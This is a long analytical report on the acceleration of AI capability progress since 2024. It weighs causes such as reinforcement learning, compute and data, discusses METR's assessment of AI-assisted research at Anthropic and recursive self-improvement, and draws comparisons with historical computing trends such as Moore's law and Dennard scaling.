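| Llama 2 (0.20) | 91% | 47% | 1.2 times a year | 6 times a year |
| Llama 3.1 (0.12) | 55% | 28% | 3.8 times a year | 62 times a year |
| Average (0.168) | 77% | 39% | 1.6 times a year | 12 times a year |

These are illustrations, because the equation treats everything except training compute as software, including the longer reasoning that reasoning models write out for each answer. They show how compute can be a major cause of progress without explaining any change in its rate. With the average k, compute adds 0.27 units a year in both periods, or about 6.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That accounts for most of the progress before the break, less than half of the faster progress after it, and none of the increase.

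To have caused the break, a driver must therefore have started or intensified at around the same time and kept adding more each year, since a single improvement would produce only a jump. We can also test drivers by comparing pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect. The scores below come from Epoch AI.

| Pair of models | What the comparison tests | ECI | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
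| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning training on the same base model | 133.1 to 139.7 | 25 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version | Reasoning training on a similar model | 135.2 to 136.2 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | A much larger pretraining run | 128.8 to 137.6 | 9 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | RL and other later training | 128.8 to 150.0 | 15 months |
| Phi-3-medium and Phi-4 | Better data, with the same model size | 121.0 to 131.0 | 8 months |

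### Testing the candidate causes

**A surge in compute.** Deliveries of AI chips surged in 2023, early enough to help with the experiments behind reasoning models, but the largest training runs did not grow correspondingly faster. GPT-4.5 fits the compute explanation worst, because it scored 5 points below the older o1 despite its very large pretraining run. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If this outside account is correct, RL and other later training produced a gain of 21 points in 15 months without new pretraining.

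**Training from human feedback.** In this method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It made chatbots much more useful, but leading developers were already using it when progress was slower. OpenAI released InstructGPT, which it had trained this way, in early 2022, more than two years before the break. GPT-4 and Claude 2, which also came before the break, had similar training.

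**Reasoning models.** DeepSeek's pair of models provides the clearest evidence that reasoning training helps, since the two share a base and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The gain between Google's two models was only one point, well within the uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without long reasoning, scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with it and 41 without it, according to a comment on MIRI's post.

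The dates of the accelerations only partly match the release of the first reasoning models. The fitted break in the ECI comes five months before that release, though a jump in September 2024 could have shifted the estimated date earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024, just after those models appeared.

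A stronger objection is that models without long reasoning also seem to have sped up in mid-2024. Long reasoning cannot have caused that directly.

A one-time gain can raise the index without making it rise faster afterward. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. With the average k, a tenfold gain is worth a one-time increase of about 9 ECI points. To keep the index rising by an extra 8 points a year, developers would need another gain of that size about every 14 months.

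**Reinforcement learning.** RL can supply such repeated gains because developers could keep increasing the compute they use for it. OpenAI used about ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1, and o3 scored 4.4 points higher after only four months. The measured speed-up is concentrated in mathematics and programming, which is also consistent with RL as a driver.

RL may also account for some of the models that reasoning leaves unexplained. A model can learn from graded tasks without writing out long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming, so some observers suspect that Anthropic trained it this way before June 2024, but Anthropic has not published enough to confirm this. If developers were increasing RL before they released the first reasoning models, that would help explain both the early date of the break and the faster gains of non-reasoning models.

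**Better data.** Microsoft's Phi models show that models could improve quickly in 2024 without long reasoning. Phi-4 scored 10 points higher than Phi-3-medium with the same 14 billion parameters. Microsoft relied heavily on machine-written text for both, but it trained Phi-4 on more text, so data quality may not explain the whole gain.

But developers had been improving their data for years, and no public evidence shows a sudden change in spring 2024. Data may have mattered more by making RL possible, which is why Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, counts the start of successful RL as largely a data breakthrough. Slow improvements in data could then have caused a fairly sudden change, though nobody has tested this by applying 2024's RL methods to base models of different ages.

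**Benchmark targeting.** Developers may train their models for the tests that appear in public comparisons, which raises scores more than real ability. This would steepen the trend only if the exaggeration kept growing, because inflating every new model's score by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged. The ECI's pace rose by about 7 points a year, so targeting would have had to inflate mid-2026 scores by roughly 16 points to explain that increase. The only measured sign of targeting is the small, statistically insignificant advantage that Ho and colleagues found on benchmarks that developers like to report, which amounts to about 3 points. Their comparison would miss any targeting that affects other benchmarks equally. Targeting probably makes recent progress look somewhat broader than it is, but it is unlikely to have caused the break.

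METR attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help with research, but that help came too late to have started the change in 2024.

The evidence therefore favours RL as the explanation, though RL depends on better base models and works partly through longer answers. The case is still circumstantial because RL's effect is hard to separate from that of longer answers. Researchers could settle the question by training one base model with different amounts of RL and testing every version with the same limit on answer length.

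### If the faster pace ends

*METR time horizons now 10x year* considers whether 2024 and 2025 were unusual and time horizons will return to doubling every seven months. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months give almost seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the older pace. Models would end up with horizons more than ten times as long as the old trend predicted, a lead of about two years. They would keep that lead even after the rate of progress fell. Further progress would then depend mostly on the drivers already at work before 2024, of which training compute is the largest on most of the estimates above.

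## Whether AI now speeds up its own development

AI helps more with research as models improve, so it could accelerate progress even if chips, money and data kept growing at their old rates. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI's work explains about 80% of the acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Benchmark results for all developers also show a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's do.

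### How the loop works

Most of the work of improving a model is small-scale research. A researcher picks an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. The ideas that work go into the next large training run. Language models can now write much of the code, start the runs, watch for errors and summarise the results. If this help leads to a better model, that model helps more with the next one.

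The value of AI help depends on how reliable it is, so that value can rise quite suddenly. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand, and checking an AI's attempt takes one. If the AI succeeds 20% of the time, the job takes nine hours on average, because the researcher checks every attempt and still does eight jobs in ten by hand. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the average falls to two hours.

Better models also attract investment, but turning that money into working chips takes one to two years. A better coding assistant helps researchers as soon as they start using it, so AI's help could make progress depart from the smooth trend that compute, capital and data would otherwise produce.

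How much faster a company moves depends on what else its research needs. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here means people's work together with the help they get from AI. To double the pace by adding labour alone, a company needs about 3.5 times as much (2^(1/0.55)).

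| Labour | R&D compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | 1.46 times |
| 3.5 times | Unchanged | 2 times |
| Unchanged | 4.7 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Extra labour alone has a limited effect because researchers who write code faster must wait for chips to run their experiments. The exponents that relate research inputs to the pace of progress are uncertain. With an exponent of 0.8 for labour, which Douglas and Verstyuk took from US research firms, 2.4 times as much labour would double the pace.

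### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages Zvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

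METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in a year as in the previous two. Different analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace is roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

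This estimate has a firmer basis than the one Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April, which depended heavily on two models. METR's data include three newer, unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

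METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's own figures, whereas outsiders could only guess whether an unusually large training run explained Mythos Preview's high scores.

Even so, the index may exaggerate the change. It consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR is less sure about messier work. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below Anthropic's normal pace, the recent pace is about 1.5 times normal.

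The error could also be in the other direction. METR notes that some growth rates have risen further recently, and that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Model 2 may be an example. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

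Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR says that because of the redactions, the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and its own staff disagree about how to read the evidence.

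There are still reasons to take that judgement seriously. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. After comparing the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's finding also differed from what it had expected. Zvi writes that its team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

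McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including the company's position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what Anthropic will do as its models become more dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### One company and the field

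When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. On the public ECI, the best models have followed nearly the same straight line since late 2024. Anthropic can speed up without changing that line, because the line depends only on the leading model at each point in time.

A company's models can improve faster because the company is catching up, even if the best public score rises no faster than before. For example, if that score and the company's own both rise by 15 points a year, but the company is 10 points behind, it must gain 25 points to draw level within the next year, 1.7 times its old pace. It may do this partly by adopting methods that its rivals already use. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, and may have sped up partly by catching up.

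AECI also uses different benchmarks from the public index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, warns that only sparse data connect Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. Using a ratio of slopes avoids some of this problem, but it does not correct for the possibility that Anthropic's researchers concentrate on the skills their own tests measure. Naam's objection that benchmark scores have risen much faster than real work inside OpenAI and Google also applies to AECI.

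The public record has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out models that companies have not released. If other developers are also holding back their best models, the field may have sped up more than public scores show. Anthropic's data can show that one leading developer's measured pace rose without faster growth in training compute. METR or someone else would need similar access to OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that the whole field has sped up in the same way.

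### Code output and staff surveys

In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa tried to estimate the true gain in a July 2026 note.

He starts from a standard economic formula:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

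Y is a researcher's total output, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI help. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, Y rises by a factor of M^β. With β at one half and M at 8, each researcher gets 2.83 times as much done.

The formula assumes a particular trade-off between code and other work, but Kwa shows that this assumption hardly matters. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding, so producing eight times the code would take an enormous gain in coding speed. A smaller gain is enough if code can easily replace other work, because researchers then spend most of their time coding.

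| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up while coding | Time spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| As in the formula above | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The quality of the code matters more. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same task. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Correcting for both effects lowers the gain to about twofold.

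Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for visualising a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. His personal central estimate is around 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

His quarterly figures also show when AI's help became important. The table below applies his simplest formula to each quarter and then the labour exponent of 0.55, with R&D compute unchanged.

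| Quarter | Code per person | Output per researcher | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These estimates could be too high, because they count every line of code as equally useful, or too low, because they assume AI gives no help with other work. They show only a modest effect in late 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part at first, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

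The calculation also explains why Anthropic's estimates sounded lower. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, the company said that AI helped more with engineering than with research judgement, and that its effect was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that this can be true even if each researcher gets almost three times as much done, because overall progress also depends on compute. By September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

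Surveys of staff give much larger numbers. The median respondent to Anthropic's March 2026 survey reported a fourfold gain in output. The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If labour had grown 12-fold, the formula would give almost four times the old pace even with no extra chips. METR measured about half that.

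Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the March figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic gains as much from its AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of that slowdown to inexperience with AI tools, which is no longer a problem for Anthropic's staff.

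In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The survey in that report had a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research by itself.

In September, Anthropic began to measure how much of its AI research and development its models do. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of this work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none had reached AL5.

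A share of tasks does not measure speed. If that 26% had needed no human time, staff would have finished their work 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Supervision reduces the gain from those tasks, but AI also saves time on others, since more than 90% of the work was at a level where AI at least collaborates.

### Dividing the credit

METR's guess that AI explains about 80% of the acceleration fits the code data fairly well. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a 1.9-fold increase is a factor of 1.67. With constant R&D compute, an increase of that size requires about 2.5 times as much labour, which is Kwa's central estimate of the gain per researcher. All other causes together account for the remaining factor of 1.14.

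Tadepalli replies that Anthropic's R&D compute grew alongside its use of AI, and that accounting for this growth cuts AI's share below half. METR's finding about training compute does not rebut this, because it does not cover experiments, and running more experiments speeds up progress even if researchers work no faster.

A rough calculation shows how his result can arise. Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. If R&D compute also grew fourfold, it would multiply the pace of progress by 4^0.45, or 1.87. By Kwa's simplest estimate of output per researcher, AI multiplies it by 1.77. AI's share of the combined increase is then 48% on a logarithmic scale, or 54% if R&D compute only tripled.

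Together, these two factors imply that progress should have become 3.3 times as fast. METR measured 1.9 times, which means that much of the extra effort did not make progress faster, probably because each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

That is a problem for Tadepalli's argument, because R&D compute was probably also growing quickly before October 2025, when Anthropic's progress was slower. If harder problems offset the growth in compute then, the same rate of growth cannot explain a faster pace now. R&D compute would have had to start growing faster, just as training compute would have needed to grow faster to explain the break in 2024. AI's help, by contrast, clearly increased sharply during 2026. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic's R&D compute began growing faster around October 2025. If it did not, METR's figure is closer to the truth.

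AI's help can't be separated exactly from compute, because it uses compute itself. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The chips they ran on could count as labour or as R&D compute.

### Whether models can choose good experiments

Faster coding doesn't remove the need for chips to run experiments, but a model that chooses better experiments can reduce that need because fewer experiments are wasted. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results.

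*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the experimental part of this ability on eight AI research problems, including selecting pretraining data and training small language models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the model was compared with the best human attempt.

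The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. If a gain of that size carried over to a developer's own research, it would have the same effect in the formula as 2.3 times as much R&D compute, which increases the pace by a factor of 1.45.

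From 2023 to December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), meaning the models have become much quicker to reach a good result. This change came shortly after the one METR found at Anthropic. The quality of the best result the models can reach within the 40 hours, regardless of the compute used, has not accelerated and has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

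TasteVal measures what models could contribute to research, but provides little evidence of how developers use them. Its problems also have clear scores and quick feedback, while a researcher at an AI company may wait weeks to learn whether a method works at full scale. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this limitation. But the models spent much less than the experts, so a larger budget might have improved their results considerably.

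### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A speed-up that needs ever more chips and staff will end when their growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, distinguishes this from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI makes progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The paper notes that many people confuse the two, and that some assume fully automated research would be enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

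A simplified version of the formula shows why it might not be. Keep the number of staff and chips fixed. Suppose that each doubling of software quality multiplies the labour available for research by 2ᵃ, but also makes the next doubling 2ᵇ times harder to achieve. The pace then changes by this factor with each doubling:

2^(0.55a − b)

Progress accelerates if 0.55a is greater than b and slows if it is smaller. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, each doubling raises the pace by 11%, and after five doublings progress is 1.7 times as fast. With b = 0.7, each doubling lowers the pace by 10%, and after five doublings progress is 40% slower. Even if full automation removes the need for human researchers, experiments still take chips and problems can get harder, so the outcome depends on the size of b.

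Better research taste would help to meet the condition because it acts like extra compute. If each doubling of software quality also multiplies the value of the available chips by 2ᶜ, the requirement becomes 0.55a + 0.45c > b. Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal estimate into a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This raised the model's probability that improving taste alone would lead to runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the exercise naive because it assumes that the three-month doubling time continues and that their eight problems represent research at leading developers.

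Informed people disagree widely because nobody knows a, b or c well. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two camps. Some researchers expect software improvements alone to fit several years of progress into one. Others expect AI to speed up research but think harder problems or a shortage of compute will keep the speedup from sustaining itself. Naam sees no sign so far that progress has accelerated.

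Anthropic's record is not yet enough to choose between them, because the company's compute kept growing throughout. Even if the pace doubled under those conditions, the loop might still fade if the supply of new chips stopped. Staff also told METR that AI still works mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Some forecasts assume that AI's contribution will keep growing as it has. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The underlying data cover only a few months of 2026, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks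 changed several times during the eleven weeks, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

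## What earlier trends in computing suggest

Computers have rapidly become faster and cheaper for about eighty years, but the pace has varied widely from decade to decade. Changes of pace as large as the one in AI since 2024 have happened before, and some lasted for decades. People have also mistaken one-off jumps for new trends. Moore's law, the best-known steady trend, lasted as long as it did because the chip industry kept adding researchers.

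### The cost of a calculation since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled the price and speed of 253 computing devices and compared them with a person using pencil and paper. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

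Nearly all of that came after the Second World War. Until then, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert calculator operator in Japan in four contests out of five. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, when electronic machines were starting to replace mechanical ones, though neighbouring years fit about as well.

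The table converts Nordhaus's growth rates into ordinary yearly falls.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computation | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

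The estimate in the first row is too uncertain to distinguish from no progress, and another of Nordhaus's comparisons gives about 3% a year. He chose the ten-year periods, so the table doesn't show exactly when the later changes happened. But the cost clearly fell much more slowly around 1980 than before or after. Someone who studied the trend in 1985 would have seen three decades of gradual slowing and might well have expected it to continue. Instead the pace more than tripled on a logarithmic scale, a larger change than the rough doubling in AI's capability indexes since 2024. Even with decades of hindsight, Nordhaus could not establish what had caused the slow period.

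Moore's law describes one part of a longer trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and ten years later he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, though Nordhaus gives the period as 18 months. By 1965 the cost of computation had already been falling quickly for two decades, on machines that had no such chips.

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Nordhaus's index had to compare systems too different for a single test, in his case adding machines and modern computers, so he joined several tests into a chain. To check whether the chain had drifted, he had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person at this arithmetic, and the chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, which is very close over such a long span.

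Short-run rates were much less reliable. Two popular benchmarks, applied to the same 30 personal computers over the same 11 months, showed improvements of 24% and 38% a year. Nordhaus asked the tests' publishers about the difference and got no explanation. AI researchers have no task as simple as addition to check their own chain of benchmarks against, and the AI trend since 2024 is short, so its slope is less certain than its direction.

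### Many S-curves, one trend

Seven technologies in turn produced the long decline in cost: manual calculation, mechanical calculators, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. Each replaced one that was running out of room to improve. A simple model shows how such a series can produce an almost steady exponential. Suppose that a new technology arrives every ten years, and that each one eventually makes computers 100 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, each contributes an S-curve, and total performance P is:

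log₁₀ P = Σ 2 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10k)/3))

Here t is time in years, k indexes the technologies, and the sum runs over all of them. Every term levels off, yet the total grows by about 58% a year, and its logarithmic growth rate stays within about 7% of the average. If one technology is missing from the series, growth falls to about a fifth of its normal rate at the worst point and recovers when the next technology arrives.

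A smooth past trend therefore shows only that earlier technologies arrived in time to continue it. Ge and colleagues fitted a series of this kind, made up of two S-curves, to recent AI models.

Dennard scaling is a well-documented example of a computing trend that ended. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power a transistor uses is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second. If every length shrinks by a factor of k, capacitance falls by the same factor and the transistor can switch k times as fast.

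| | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² times | k² times |
| Switching speed | k times | k times |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² times | Unchanged |
| Power per unit of area | Unchanged | k² times |

With k at 1.4, a new generation of chips has twice as many transistors in the same area, runs 40% faster and gets no hotter. This held for about three decades. By the mid-2000s, engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because at low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off. The right-hand column then applied, and each generation would have produced twice as much heat in the same area. In 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 processor.

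Nordhaus's data end at almost the same time. The median machine in his sample for 2000–2006 ran at 1.8 gigahertz, and clock speeds had been rising by about 32% a year. Twenty more years at that rate would have brought them to about 460 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz.

Transistors went on shrinking, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. This helps only if a program can divide its work. Amdahl's law gives the gain from n processors when a share p of the work can run in parallel:

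speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A program that can divide 90% of its work among 64 processors runs 8.8 times as fast as it would on one, but a program that can divide 99.9% runs 60 times as fast. Neural networks belong to the second group, because they consist mostly of multiplications that don't depend on one another. Graphics chips suited them very well, because manufacturers had designed these chips to calculate many points of an image at once. The overall trend continued after 2005, but for a narrower range of programs than before, and AI programs were among those that benefited most.

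Whether the fall in computing costs slowed at that point depends on what is counted. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century, but only tenfold every 10 to 16 years since about 2008. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) includes new types of chip and cloud computing, and finds no slowdown before the mid-2010s. Our World in Data estimates that speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years for the graphics processors that AI uses, less than half the pace Nordhaus recorded for the 1990s.

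### The researchers behind Moore's law

New technologies do not arrive by themselves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Under Moore's law, chip density grew at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers rose. Doubling it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that productivity fell 6.8% a year. At that rate, an 18-fold decline takes a little over forty years.

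If chip density doubles every two years, 42 years gives 21 doublings, or a gain of about two million times. If the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over that period at a steady rate, each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before (18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15). Had the industry kept its research staff at the level of the early 1970s, each doubling would have taken 15% longer than the last. The industry would have achieved about ten doublings in those 42 years, making chips roughly 1,000 times as dense.

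Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the paper's title. It argues that the latest doubling adds millions of times as many transistors to a given area as the first one did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people, and that there is no reason to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. The objection is fair, but anyone who wanted the exponential growth to continue still had to keep adding researchers.

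AI's progress also depends on rising inputs, but they are rising much faster than they did in chip research, which needed 18 times as many researchers over about four decades. The cost of training a leading AI model is growing 3.5-fold a year, a rate at which it rises 18-fold in 2.3 years. The comparison is imperfect, because it sets a headcount against a budget and because training costs started from a very low level. Still, an industry can add 7% more researchers a year for four decades, but it can't keep multiplying its spending by 3.5 every year for even one.

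### The breaks of 2010 and 2015

The computing power used to train AI systems followed Moore's law for most of the field's history, then grew faster. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the compute used in the final training run of each of 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
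|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary models | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3 times |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3 times |

Before 2010, the amount of compute researchers used grew mainly because the same money bought more of it. Then they found that neural networks with many layers (deep learning) kept improving with more compute, and that graphics chips could supply it cheaply. Many accounts date this change to AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because researchers were training networks on graphics chips by 2006 and had built networks as deep as AlexNet by 2010. The doubling time for compute is nearly the same with either date.

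In 2010, researchers began to think it worthwhile to use more hardware, but chips did not start improving three times as fast. The change in 2024 was similar, because developers found a new use for compute in reinforcement learning (RL) while the size of the largest training runs stayed on its earlier trend.

The second change came in late 2015 with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, when large companies began to train a few models with about 100 times as much compute as the trend implied. Sevilla and colleagues report outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. After the jump, training compute grew no faster for these large models than for ordinary ones, and apparently grew more slowly. The 2015 change was therefore a one-off jump by a small group of rich developers, unlike the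 change in growth rate in 2010.

The division into two groups is partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that selected the same ones. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

In 2024, with three times as much data, Epoch AI replaced the two groups with one, the ten largest models at each date. Growth in this group's training compute slowed to 4.2 times a year at some point between late 2016 and mid-2019. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that earlier experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale them up quickly by using idle capacity, until a run needed more than about 10²² FLOP and a large cluster of its own. If it is right, RL may follow the same course, growing very fast while it uses little compute and more slowly once it competes for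 whole data centres.

### How often technologies leave their trend

The history of computing contains few breaks, but computing is only one technology. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden leaps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures a leap by how many years ahead of the trend it came. If a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

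Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Many of these discontinuities came from sparse or erratic data, in which a large deviation means little. After setting those aside, the researchers counted ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

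These figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary technology leaps ahead, because the researchers chose trends that they expected to contain leaps. They describe the frequency they found as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, a trend had a large, clear discontinuity in only about 0.1% of years. Grace (2020) adds in *Discontinuous progress in history* that much of the data seems somewhat unreliable and that the method involves many judgements, though she expects the broad picture to hold.

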